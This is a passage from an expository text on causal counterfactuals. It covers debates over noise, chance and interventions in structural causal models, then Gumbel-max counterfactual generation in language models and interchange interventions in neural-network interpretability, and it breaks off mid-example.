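Every calculation so far has changed a mechanism and held the noise fixed. That makes sense if the noise represents real circumstances that nobody measured, such as a patient's constitution. But we can write any chance process as a function of a random number, and that number may not represent anything real.

The choice can change the answer to a counterfactual question. *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) uses a model in which the length of a headache depends on its severity, the dose of aspirin and a noise factor that multiplies the result. Suppose doubling the dose halves the duration (the numbers here are invented). A friend takes one tablet for a headache that would typically last four hours at that dose. It lasts six, so her noise factor is 1.5. How long would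 it have lasted with a double-strength tablet?

If the factor reflects her weight or general health, it would have been the same with the stronger tablet, and the answer is three hours. If it reflects how much of the drug happened to be in that tablet, the stronger tablet would have had its own factor, which we know nothing about, and the median answer is two hours.

An SCM does not strictly require us to keep all the noise the same in a counterfactual, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that it does. We can give each tablet its own noise variable and let the mechanism use the one for the chosen tablet. But we still have to decide which noise to keep, and a survey of aspirin users can't settle that, because we observe each headache with only one choice of tablet.

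### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid made the best-known case against relying on such choices in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000). No trial lets us see the same patient's outcome both with and without treatment, so models that fit the same data can disagree about how many patients the treatment saves or harms. Dawid argued that no conclusion should depend on which of these models we use, and that a doctor can choose a treatment without deciding between them.

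In the earlier trial, 75% of treated patients and 25% of untreated ones recover. If only the number of recoveries matters, the doctor should treat, whatever share of patients would have recovered with or without treatment. That share matters only to someone who thinks harming a patient with a treatment is worse than failing to cure one.

The argument resumed in 2023 over personalised treatment. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl wanted to use the probability that a treatment would benefit or harm a patient. Dawid and Stephen Senn replied that fixed responses make sense only on "a fully Laplacean view of the universe", in which its present state and the laws of physics determine the whole future. Even then, they wrote, it is hard to accommodate a doctor who is free to decide, or conditions that arise after the treatment. They added that our predictions have to be probabilistic anyway, because we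 never have the information needed to predict the future exactly.

Pearl's main reply to Dawid is that a counterfactual is a compact prediction. Suppose a resistor carries 2 amps at 10 volts. By Ohm's law, it would have carried 4 amps at 20 volts. The resistance persists, so we can test this by raising the voltage a minute later, even though we can't change what it was before. This is a good answer for resistors, and perhaps for chronic illnesses, but not for a patient who has died, because we can't try another treatment on them.

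Data can also restrict the joint distribution that Dawid distrusts, as the combined trial and observational data did in the drug model. Some questions are about that distribution. For example, a court deciding whether a chemical caused a man's illness has to ask whether he would have been healthy without it. Dawid's objection is strongest for decisions about future patients, where the separate distributions are usually enough, and weaker for questions about blame.

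### Leaving chance in the mechanisms

*Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) keeps counterfactuals but allows the same inputs to lead to several outcomes, each with its own probability. Beckers doesn't claim that the world is indeterministic. Something may determine whether each patient recovers, but we may not be able to represent it as variables in a stable function.

Beckers answers a counterfactual about a fully observed case by changing each variable's probability table. In the row for the causes that were actually present, he gives the outcome that occurred probability 1, and he leaves the other rows unchanged. He then intervenes and runs the changed model. This assumes that what the actual causes produced gives no information about what other causes would have produced.

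Our patient in the trial went untreated and didn't recover. The row for untreated patients now gives her no chance of recovery, and the row for treated patients still gives her a 75% chance. The probability that treatment would have cured her is therefore 0.75, whereas the deterministic account gave a range from 2/3 to 1. By the same rule, there is a 0.75 probability that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without treatment.

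The changed row also handles the coin that landed heads. If nothing had been different, it would certainly have landed heads, even though the toss was random.

Galhotra and Halpern reach 0.75 by another route. Under their assumption that the outcomes with and without treatment are independent, the share of patients who recover either way is $t = 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$. The formula from the trial then gives

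$$\frac{0.75 - 0.1875}{0.75} = 0.75.$$

| Assumption about the two outcomes | $t$ | Probability that treatment would have cured her |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment never prevents a recovery | 0.25 | 2/3 |
| The outcomes are independent | 0.1875 | 3/4 |
| Nobody recovers both with and without treatment | 0 | 1 |

Galhotra and Halpern build an ordinary deterministic SCM for this, with a noise variable that picks one of the four response functions. The answer of 0.75 depends on assuming independence, which a deterministic model can also do, so the mechanisms don't need to involve chance. For this question, whether we call the mechanism deterministic is a matter of vocabulary.

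The independence assumption has two parts. The first is that the mechanisms of different variables are independent, which Halpern and Richardson have shown is equivalent to the conditional independences that any Bayesian network already assumes. The second is that the outcomes of a single variable under different settings of its causes are independent. The second part produces the 0.75, and the equivalence result doesn't cover it. Galhotra and Halpern think the second part is reasonable when we can observe all the causes of a variable and they screen it off from everything else. The probability then depends only on ordinary conditional probabilities, which we can estimate without an experiment.

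Beckers likewise calls it a very strong assumption that a network of tables already contains every relevant variable. The trial shows how much hangs on it. Suppose half the patients carry the gene from the earlier example, so that with treatment all carriers recover but only half of the others do. A third of the untreated patients who fail to recover are carriers, so once we add the gene to the model, Beckers's method gives

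$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

If instead treatment cured every carrier and left the others' recovery rate at one half, the answer would be 5/6. The figure of 0.75 was right only if no such gene existed. The best argument for the range from 2/3 to 1 is that it includes all three answers and remains valid whatever we later learn about the causes of recovery.

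Beckers conjectures that his method and Galhotra and Halpern's are equivalent, perhaps up to technical details. The two methods agree on our patient, but they seem to differ when a question involves two hypothetical worlds. Suppose two equally good nurses were on duty. Could our patient have recovered if nurse A had treated her, but not if nurse B had? Under Galhotra and Halpern's method this is impossible, because the nurse isn't a cause of recovery and the same response function applies in both worlds. Beckers's definition makes the two hypothetical worlds independent once we know the actual one, so the probability is $0.75 \times 0.25$, or about 19%.

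### Would the coin have landed the same way?

*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (Barbero, 2026) also lets one cause have several possible effects, but doesn't assign them probabilities. This suits a law such as "a cannonball fired at this angle lands within a certain range", where we may know the range but nothing about the distribution within it. Because an intervention can leave several outcomes open, a model has to describe a set of possible situations, which Barbero calls a team.

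If laws are indeterministic, computing a counterfactual can change variables that the intervention doesn't affect, which can't happen with deterministic laws. Suppose Bob tosses a coin on one planet and gets heads, while Alice stands still on another, and we ask what would have happened if Alice had jumped. If we hold only the exogenous variables fixed and recompute the rest, we toss Bob's coin again, and it may land tails. Barbero prevents this by keeping the actual value of every variable that isn't downstream of the intervention.

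Barbero treats variables downstream of an intervention differently from Beckers. Suppose Alice tosses a coin and it lands heads. Would it have landed heads if she had tossed it? Beckers says yes, because she did toss it and it did land heads. Barbero says it might have landed tails, because an intervention forces a new toss.

Barbero defends this with an example in which the Swiss government tosses a coin and will declare war on Luxembourg if it lands tails. It lands heads. Barbero argues that on Beckers's reading we would conclude that tossing a coin is a safe way to run foreign policy. Beckers had already objected that statements about tossing the coin again are predictions about another toss, which seems right. A government planning its next toss is asking an interventional question, and Beckers's models give tails a chance there too. Counterfactuals about the toss that took place are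 different. If we treated a patient and she recovered, it would be odd to say that she might not have recovered had we treated her.

Different laws hold under the two readings. Composition, the law that forcing a variable to its actual value changes nothing, holds fully under Beckers's reading but only in a weaker form under Barbero's. Reversibility, which was associated with unique solutions in deterministic models, still holds in Barbero's models of a single situation without causal cycles, even though an intervention may have several outcomes.

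Barbero gives one complete set of axioms for models of a single situation and another for teams. He reports that the axioms he published in 2024 turned out to be unsound, so the extension to several outcomes was evidently less straightforward than Halpern had suggested in 2000. Beckers gives complete axioms for his own models, in which every intervention has one or more outcomes.

### The closest possible world

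David Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) evaluates a counterfactual by what happens in the most similar possible worlds where its condition holds, and doesn't mention mechanisms. This explains why adding to a condition can reverse the conclusion. In his example, the party would have been lively if Otto had come, but dreary if Otto and Anna had both come. An SCM allows for this too, since setting one variable and setting two are different interventions. Galles and Pearl found that the laws of composition and effectiveness hold on both accounts.

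Lewis's account and the deterministic SCM account differ when several worlds are equally similar to ours and our patient recovers in only some of them. For Lewis, it is then false that she would have recovered with treatment, and also false that she wouldn't have. We can say only that she might have recovered and might not have. In an acyclic deterministic SCM, each scenario has one outcome, so one of the two statements is true even if nobody can find out which. Beckers sides with Lewis here. Dawid's complaint about fixed responses concerns the same feature of the deterministic account, so the philosophical dispute has a practical counterpart in medicine.

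Lewis also needs a measure of similarity. He imagines kangaroos without tails. If their tracks in the sand stay the same, something other than tails must be making the marks, and if their genes stay the same, genes must work differently. Making a world more like ours in one respect makes it less like ours in another. Pearl replies that structural counterfactuals need no such measure because they "rest directly on the mechanisms". This is an advantage, because anyone with the equations can compute the answer. But we need the equations, and interventions set variables to definite values, whereas Lewis's theory also covers conditions such as "if she had taken one drug or the other". According to Barbero, several recent proposals extend interventions to such cases, for example to pressing any button on a remote control.

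### Changing the noise instead

An intervention leaves the past unchanged and overrides one mechanism. This violates a law, much like the "small miracle" that Lewis allowed just before the event in question. We can instead keep every mechanism intact and suppose that the circumstances were different. Julius von Kügelgen and his co-authors (2023) call the results backtracking counterfactuals. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that the definition uses a joint distribution over the actual and counterfactual circumstances.

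Joe did homework at level 1, and his noise values were $u_X = 0.5$, $u_H = 0.75$ and $u_Y = 0.75$. What would he have scored if he had done homework at level 2?

The interventional answer was 1.90. It overrides the homework mechanism and leaves his session time at 0.5.

For a backtracking answer, we need new noise values that produce homework at level 2 through the original mechanism, $H := 0.5X + U_H$. Many pairs do so, and we might choose the pair closest to Joe's actual values. If we measure each change in standard deviations and minimise the sum of the squares, $u_X$ rises from 0.5 to 1 and $u_H$ from 0.75 to 1.5. This gives $0.5 \times 1 + 1.5 = 2$, as required. The exam noise doesn't need to change, so

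$$Y = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 + 0.75 = 2.25.$$

The extra 0.35 comes from the sessions. If Joe had done more homework in the ordinary way, he would probably have spent more time in sessions as well, and sessions raise the score directly.

A teacher deciding whether to set Joe more homework needs the figure of 1.90, while someone wondering how a term in which Joe worked harder would have gone would use 2.25. Backtracking is also more natural when overriding a law makes little sense. If Mars had been elsewhere in the sky last night, we would suppose that it had long been on a different course, not that it had jumped there.

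Backtracking reintroduces the similarity measure that Pearl wanted to avoid. If we measure the changes to Joe's noise in raw units instead of standard deviations, his score becomes 2.18, and the SCM doesn't specify which measure to use. The choice between the two readings changes the answer, but we can't settle the dispute by asking which is correct in general, because they answer different questions.

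### Which actions count as interventions?

So far we have assumed that we know what it means to set a variable. *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, by Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, begins with a dialogue that shows a problem with this assumption. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, and finds that A now always equals 1. Sofia tells him he must have intervened on A as well.

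If Sofia accepts only actions that leave A alone, her prediction can never fail. Someone who believes that B causes A could protect that model the same way. More generally, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention only when it changes the intended mechanism and leaves the rest of the model intact, every causal Bayesian network that fits the observational data is automatically right about interventions too.

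They then list four requirements that look reasonable for any rule about which actions count:

- An action that has the effects the model predicts for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted effects.
- Whether an action counts doesn't depend on which other interventions we have chosen to model.
- An action that creates dependences the causal graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

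Only the circular rule meets all four, so we have to give something up. We could count every action that sets B to 5, even if it also changes A, as long as it creates no forbidden dependences. Omar's experiment would then refute Sofia. But a clumsy experiment would also refute a good model, because few actions in practice change only one thing.

Jørgensen and colleagues also consider counting only the simplest action that implements an intervention. Suppose sedentary volunteers smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week so that we can measure the effect on their hearts. If they also start exercising to compensate, we would discard the results, because exercising is not part of the simplest way to take up smoking. This matches common sense, but it requires a measure of how simple an action is. Pearl's mechanisms determine what follows from an intervention in the model, but to connect the intervention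 to an action in the world, we may still have to judge similarity, as in Lewis's kangaroo example.

The choice of action can even change the direction of an effect. In one of their examples, each unit of LDL cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease by 2 (on an arbitrary scale), and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. Adding a unit of either raises total cholesterol by one unit, but a model that contains only total cholesterol predicts that the risk rises by 0.5 in both cases. However much data we have on total cholesterol and heart disease, we can't say what would have happened to a patient if their total cholesterol had been higher unless we know how it would have been raised.

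An artificial neural network is an unusually easy case. Its program settles what it means to set a neuron's activation to a given value.

### Is ordinary probability enough?

Pearl says that we can't answer causal questions "without snapping out of statistical vocabulary". The statistician Andrew Gelman finds it "baffling" that Pearl and his colleagues wrap statistical problems in a causal structure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues agree with Gelman, because they answer both interventional and counterfactual questions by ordinary inference on a joint distribution that includes the hypothetical setting.

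In the aspirin example, people with worse headaches take more aspirin, so those who take a high dose may have longer headaches even if aspirin works. To find the effect of assigning a dose, Mlodozeniec and colleagues add a second set of variables for the hypothetical setting. They assume that headaches are as severe in this setting as in the real one, that duration depends on dose and severity in the same way, and that the dose no longer depends on severity. They then calculate the effect using ordinary probability, and the result is correct if these assumptions hold.

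The do-operator expresses the same three assumptions in a shorter form, so on this question both methods give the same number. Mlodozeniec and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement is mainly semantic, because Pearl uses "statistical" only for associations between observed variables. The best argument for their approach is that it also covers backtracking and lets us keep some of the noise and redraw the rest.

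The best argument for the causal notation is that one graph covers every intervention, so we don't have to restate the assumptions for each hypothetical setting. The notation also requires us to specify the direction of the arrows, which the data alone may not determine.

Some philosophers have made the much stronger claim that causal relations are nothing more than patterns of correlation. Papineau once held this view but rejects it in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (2025). In one version, A causes B if the two are correlated, everything correlated with A is also correlated with B, and something correlated with B isn't correlated with A. B usually meets the last condition because it has other causes unrelated to A.

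One of Papineau's objections is that quantities can be correlated without any causal link. The water level in Venice and the price of bread in London have both risen since 1800, so each is informative about the other, but neither affects the other and they need not have a common cause. This doesn't count against Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who put their causal assumptions into the joint distribution instead of inferring them from correlations.

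Papineau proposes to explain causation by laws arranged in a causal order, with exogenous noise terms that are independent of one another. If he is right, this independence is part of what makes one thing a cause of another, so the noise terms must stand for something real, even when we can't say what it is.

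## What would a language model have written under another prompt?

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A neural network takes in the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A sampler then picks one token at random using those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. We know the network's part exactly, since the program computes it. But to work out how a model that answered one prompt would have answered another, we also have to settle what the sampler would have picked, and the probabilities don't determine that.

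### A sampler with reusable noise

In an SCM, the sampler has to be a fixed function of the probabilities and some noise. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, independently chose the Gumbel-max method. For each token $i$ it draws a noise value $g_i$ from the standard Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-g})$. It then picks the token with the highest score:

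$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i\, (\log p_i + g_i)$$

To see why this gives each token the right probability, imagine that each token $i$ has an alarm clock that rings at a random moment, at an average rate of $p_i$ per minute. The score has the same distribution as minus the logarithm of the waiting time, so the token with the highest score is the one whose clock rings first. The probability that a given clock rings first is its share of the total rate, which is $p_i$ because the rates add up to 1.

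Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the original prompt and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 under a new one. In one run the noise values are 0.2, 1.5 and 0.4.

| Token | Noise | Score, original prompt | Score, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | −0.31 | −1.00 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Third | 0.4 | −1.90 | −1.90 |

The sampler picks the second token under both prompts. The same would happen with any noise that led it to pick the second token under the original prompt, because the new prompt raises that token's score by 0.69, lowers the first token's by 0.69 and leaves the third's unchanged. Replaying such noise therefore always gives the second token again, whereas a fresh run under the new prompt picks it with probability 0.6.

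In a text of several tokens, each position has its own set of noise values. Once the replay picks a different token, the network's later probabilities may change because it is working from different text, even though the noise stays the same. An extra word early in the new text also shifts everything after it to later positions, where it is paired with noise from a different part of the original.

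Someone who runs the sampler can record the noise. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerate the noise values from it. When a replay begins in the middle of an answer, restarting from the original seed would give the first new token the noise used for the answer's first token. The epidemic programs in an earlier section had the same problem.

### Inferring the noise from a finished text

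If nobody recorded the noise, we need abduction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the following procedure draws noise from the correct distribution given the text. At each position:

1. Draw the winning score from a standard Gumbel distribution. It doesn't matter which token won, because the time of the first ring is independent of which clock rings.
2. For every other token, draw a score from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log p_i$, restricted to values below the winning score.
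3. Subtract $\log p_i$ from each score to get the noise.

In the example, the winning score might be 0.30 and the other two −0.31 and −1.90, which gives the noise values in the table. Other noise values fit the same text, so repeating the procedure can produce several counterfactual texts. If the new text is longer than the original, the extra positions get fresh noise. The procedure needs the probability of every token at every position, which isn't available for many commercial models.

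### Counterfactual stability

Michael Oberst and David Sontag proposed Gumbel-max SCMs in 2019 for problems in reinforcement learning. They wanted a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose the sampler picked token $y$, and the probabilities then change from $p$ to $p'$. If

$$\frac{p'_y}{p_y} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j},$$

the counterfactual token can't be $j$. In other words, the outcome can only change to a token whose probability grew by a larger factor.

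Gumbel replay has this property because changing the prompt adds $\log(p'_i/p_i)$ to each token $i$'s score. Token $y$ already had a higher score than $j$ and gains at least as much, so its score stays higher. With only two tokens, stability amounts to the monotonicity assumption used for treatments and recoveries, and it determines a single answer. With three or more, it only rules out some answers.

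The inverse-distribution construction gives another sampler with the same output probabilities. It assigns each token an interval of the values that the uniform draw $U$ can take. In the three-token example, this sampler also keeps the second token, whatever order the tokens are in.

If the sampler originally picked the third token, the result of reusing $U$ depends on the order of the tokens. In the order first, second, third, $U$ must have been above 0.9. The third token still covers that range under the new prompt, so the sampler picks it again. In the order first, third, second, $U$ was between 0.6 and 0.7. The second token covers that range under the new prompt, so the outcome is certain to change. Gumbel replay keeps the third token with probability 77% in any order.

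The inverse-distribution sampler can also violate stability. Suppose the new probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so that the second and third tokens both double. If the second token was originally picked, Gumbel replay keeps it. In the inverse-distribution sampler, with the tokens in numerical order, $U$ was between 0.6 and 0.9, and the third token now covers everything above 0.8. The outcome therefore switches to the third token one time in three, even though both probabilities doubled. The numbering of a vocabulary is arbitrary, so it is hard to see why it should affect what a model would have written.

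Ravfogel and colleagues give another argument for Gumbel noise, based on the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 description of choice as adding independent noise to each option's value and picking the highest. If a sampler works this way, with $\log p_i$ as the values and more than two options, only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities. But this makes the method unique only among samplers of Thurstone's kind. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they start from Thurstone because of precedent, and that other stable samplers exist.

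### Captain Lyra and the Louvre

Chatzi and colleagues tested replay on Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. In one example, Llama wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island, reaches for its gold and ends up alone. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and generated the rest again. A fresh run diverged from the original after a few words. The replay matched the original for another sentence and a half, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story.

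They then took answers to 2,000 questions from real chat logs and made two edited versions of each, one with a randomly chosen token replaced in the first half and one with a token replaced in the second half. Across these 4,000 texts, replays were closer to the originals than fresh runs were for both models, as measured by edit distance (the number of characters or tokens one has to change). This also held when the sampler considered only the most likely tokens, a common practice that can break stability because a token may drop out of the permitted set. On Llama, they also tried replay with the inverse-distribution sampler, and its edit distances fell between those of the other two methods.

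Chatzi and colleagues also used replay to look for bias. They had Llama generate census records for 114 fictional people with an income, changed each person's sex, and replayed the rest of the record. Most men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most women the same or a higher income if they had been men. This wasn't visible in the original records, where men and women had the same median income. Enough fresh runs would show the same average effect, but the claim about most individuals depends on how the sampler pairs the two versions of each person.

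Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt. Two of their interventions edited the weights of GPT2-XL, one to make it place the Louvre in Rome and the other to make it place koalas in New Zealand. To look for side effects, they had the original model continue 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences, inferred the noise, and replayed it through the edited model. Few of these sentences had anything to do with museums or koalas, so a perfectly targeted edit would have left nearly all of them unchanged. The edit distance between the original and replayed continuations was 10–15%, even though weight editing was the most precise of the techniques they tested, which also included instruction tuning and changes to internal activations.

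They also replayed 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. Rome appeared in 54.6% of the new versions and Paris in 45.4%. The Paris figure probably overstates how often the edit fails, because noise inferred from a sentence about Paris makes "Paris" more likely in the replay. Other details also changed. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108.

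### Comparing two models on the same noise

Two different models can also share noise. Suppose one model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.70 and another with probability 0.75. If they run independently, exactly one of them is right 40% of the time, mostly by chance. If they share the same Gumbel noise for "yes" and "no", the better model is right whenever the other is, so they differ only 5% of the time. Estimating the gap in their accuracy to a given precision then takes about an eighth as many runs.

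*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) shows, in theory and in experiments, that sharing noise can reduce the number of samples needed on benchmarks and can change the ranking when evaluators compare models in pairs. In the example, the better model wins 56% of the decided comparisons when the runs are independent and all of them when the noise is shared. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so the pairwise score partly reflects whether the noise is shared.

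### Is a fresh run already the counterfactual?

Beckers (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that we can find out what a model would have written under another prompt by running it on that prompt. In his account of chance, described in the previous section, an observation changes only the probabilities for the causes that were actually present. Every token of an answer depends on the whole prompt, so a different prompt changes the causes of every token, and the original answer has no bearing on the new one. Beckers proves that the counterfactual distribution is then the model's ordinary distribution for the new prompt, which anyone with access to the model can sample.

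Beckers adds that Gumbel replay describes neither the actual system nor the one its makers intend. The actual sampler is a deterministic program whose seed may come from the clock. The likeliest answer to another prompt could then depend on whether we also imagine asking on Wednesday instead of Tuesday, even though the day is irrelevant to the question. The intended sampler is purely random, so there is no noise to hold fixed. Replay substitutes a third sampler, chosen because it keeps outputs similar. He concludes that replay answers the narrower question of what the output might have been if the prompt had been different and the output had stayed close to the original.

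Gumbel noise also affects the counterfactual probabilities in ways that stability does not require. In an example Beckers takes from other work, three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second one occurs. Under the new condition, the probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability allows both remaining outcomes. A fresh run gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but Gumbel replay gives 0.35 and 0.65. The difference comes from the shape of the noise distribution. Neither outcome occurred the first time, which rules out the very high noise values that would help the less likely one occur under the new condition.

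Beckers suggests that one can get stability without Gumbel noise by removing the tokens that stability forbids and rescaling the new probabilities of the rest. The table compares the methods on the three-token example, listing the probabilities of the first, second and third tokens in order.

| Original token | Gumbel replay | Fresh run | Fresh run, forbidden tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50%, 46%, 4% | 30%, 60%, 10% | 30%, 60%, 10% |
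| Second | 0%, 100%, 0% | 30%, 60%, 10% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| Third | 0%, 23%, 77% | 30%, 60%, 10% | 0%, 86%, 14% |

The table shows that Beckers's filter yields answers that, averaged over everything the model originally wrote, don't match its probabilities under the new prompt. The original prompt produces the three tokens 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Averaged with those weights, the replays give 30%, 60% and 10%, exactly the model's probabilities under the new prompt, while the filtered runs give 18%, 75% and 7%.

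The fresh run is also awkward because Beckers's account returns the original output with certainty when the prompt is unchanged, but makes the output an independent draw after any change, however trivial. In another of his examples, an input has no effect on a uniform choice among 1,000 values. If we change the input, the original value has a one in a thousand chance of recurring under his account, whereas stability keeps it with certainty. Someone who thinks of each run as a new coin toss will find the independent draw natural, but someone who wants to know what difference the input made will prefer stability.

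Replay is easiest to defend when the sampler uses Gumbel noise and someone has recorded it, as in Chatzi and colleagues' experiments. Replay then computes what that program would have produced. Beckers is right that this isn't a fact about the network alone, because the same network with another sampler would have other counterfactuals. The defence is weaker for Ravfogel and colleagues, who inferred Gumbel noise for sentences that an ordinary sampler had produced.

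The choice between replay and a fresh run depends on the purpose. Replay suits a writer who wants to change one detail of a text and keep the rest, or a researcher who wants to compare two models using less computation. A common way to explain a model's output is to find a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different answer. A fresh run is better for this, because replay makes such changes harder to find. A fresh run is also the natural standard for checking a model's own account of how it would have responded to another prompt.

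### Comparing meanings instead of tokens

Gumbel replay tends to keep the original tokens, even when they mean something different under the new prompt. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which a language model chooses actions by number. When a bear appears, the model picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion in the jungle instead, option 2 would have been to confront the animal. Gumbel replay still favours option 2, which turns a cautious choice into a reckless one.

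Their method adds a variable $Y$ for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious or brave. It infers the noise behind the meaning, works out the counterfactual meaning $y'$ in the new situation $s'$, and then chooses among the model's possible actions $a'$ with probabilities

$$P(a' \mid y', s') = \frac{P(y' \mid s', a')\, P(a' \mid s')}{P(y' \mid s')}.$$

Suppose the model would flee from the lion with probability 0.3, confront it with probability 0.5 and hide with probability 0.2. If the counterfactual meaning is "cautious", the method drops confrontation and rescales the other probabilities to 0.6 for fleeing and 0.4 for hiding. The method needs only samples from the model, though often a lot of them. Pona and colleagues prove that, on average, the results match the model's ordinary behaviour in the new situation.

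They tested it on 250 short biographies from GPT2-XL, after changing the model's internal activations to try to switch the subject from male to female. The most probable profession changed in 4% of cases, compared with 40% for token-level replay. With Reddit comments, they changed the last token of the prompt and tracked the emotion expressed. For GPT2-XL, the emotion changed in 2% of cases, compared with 32% for token-level replay. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 5% and 37%.

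These scores measure how well a method preserves the category it was built to preserve, so we should expect a large advantage. The advantage was smaller when another language model discovered the categories automatically. With Llama on the Reddit comments, for example, the category changed in 41% of cases, compared with 67% for the baseline. The user also has to decide which aspects of meaning matter. A method that preserves professions would hide a real effect of gender on profession, which someone auditing the model for bias would want to find.

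### An agent that acts on a network

When a model's output sets off events in the world, those events have their own noise. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied a Llama 3 8B agent that configures a 5G base station from an operator's written request and then reports on the network's performance. They asked what the report would have contained if the operator had requested something else.

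The method replays the agent's recorded Gumbel noise under the new request to get a new configuration. The noise in the operator's network, such as changes in signal strength, is unknown, so a neural network infers it from the performance the operator saw. A simplified simulator then runs the new configuration with the inferred noise, and the agent writes a new report, again with its recorded noise.

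In these experiments, a more detailed simulation stood in for the real network, so the true counterfactual could be computed. Over 100 test cases, the mean absolute error in data speed was 0.15 with this method, 0.28 for a fresh run on the detailed simulation, and 0.33 for a fresh run on the simplified one. GPT-4, acting as a judge, picked the method's report as the closest to the true one in 92 cases.

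The counterfactual treated as true here comes from rerunning the detailed simulation with the same seed, so it could be wrong for the same reason as the reruns of the epidemic programs.

Because the inferred noise is uncertain, Farzaneh and colleagues also generate several reports for each question and keep a varied selection. They use 150 cases with known answers to set the rules for which reports to keep and when to stop generating. If new cases resemble those 150, these sets contain at least one acceptable report at a rate the operator chooses in advance. A large, varied set is a sign that the operator should not rely on any single report.

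### Rewriting a student's work

In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) infer noise for text written by students rather than by a model. They wanted to show students a better version of their own work instead of an exemplary essay by someone else. Their program infers noise that would have led a language model to produce the student's text, then reuses that noise while instructing the model to write a version that deserves a higher or lower score.

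They also multiply the noise by an adjustable factor $\beta$, and larger values keep the rewrite closer to the original. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 for summaries of reading passages and 0.05 for longer essays. Unless $\beta$ is 1, the rewrites don't follow the language model's probabilities, so they aren't strictly counterfactuals of the model. They aren't counterfactuals of the student either, since students plan and revise instead of drawing one token after another. McNichols and colleagues call the Gumbel-max SCM "a modeling choice rather than a discovered structure".

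That matters little if the aim is a useful rewrite. The table shows the effect of the noise on a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained for the task. Similarity is based on edit distance, and accuracy is the agreement between the intended score and an automated marker's score. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Texts | Similarity without noise | Similarity with noise | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
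|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.324 | 0.391 | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| Essays | 0.224 | 0.477 | 0.608 | 0.404 |

For summaries, the rewrites became somewhat more similar to the student's text, with almost no downside. For essays, the gain in similarity was much larger, but the rewrites missed the intended score more often. Four teachers then compared the summary rewrites with those from a model simply told to change as little as possible. In 200 comparisons, they judged the Gumbel version closer to the student's text 64 times and the other version closer 39 times, with 97 ties. They found the two about equally useful for teaching.

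## What can be asked about the inside of a trained network?

A trained neural network is itself an SCM, and we know every part of it. Its endogenous variables are the activations, the numbers that its neurons output. The mechanism of a neuron multiplies the activations of the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds them up and applies a simple function. The input is the scenario. (A language model's sampler adds noise, but the network itself is deterministic.)

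Counterfactuals in this SCM have exact answers. Abduction is trivial, because we can run the network on the input and record every activation. We then overwrite one activation and run the later layers as usual. Autonomy, the assumption that the other mechanisms work as before, holds by construction, because overwriting an activation leaves the other neurons' weights unchanged. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with weather, brains and economies, whose variables nobody can measure or manipulate so precisely.

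But a complete list of such answers wouldn't explain much, because a large network has far too many activations for anyone to follow. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs, therefore look for a much smaller SCM that describes the same computation using variables people understand.

### Copying an activation between runs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduce their method with a network that adds three whole numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. A person might add the first two and then add the third. To test whether the network does the same, we can use an interchange intervention:

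1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3).
2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record the activations.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace one activation with its value from the source run.
4. Do the same to the intermediate sum in the readable model, and compare the outputs.

In the readable model, the sum of the first two numbers becomes $4 + 5 = 9$, so the output is $9 + 3 = 12$. Suppose the network has two neurons between input and output. The first holds $x + y$, the second holds $z$, and the output adds them.

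| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 15 |
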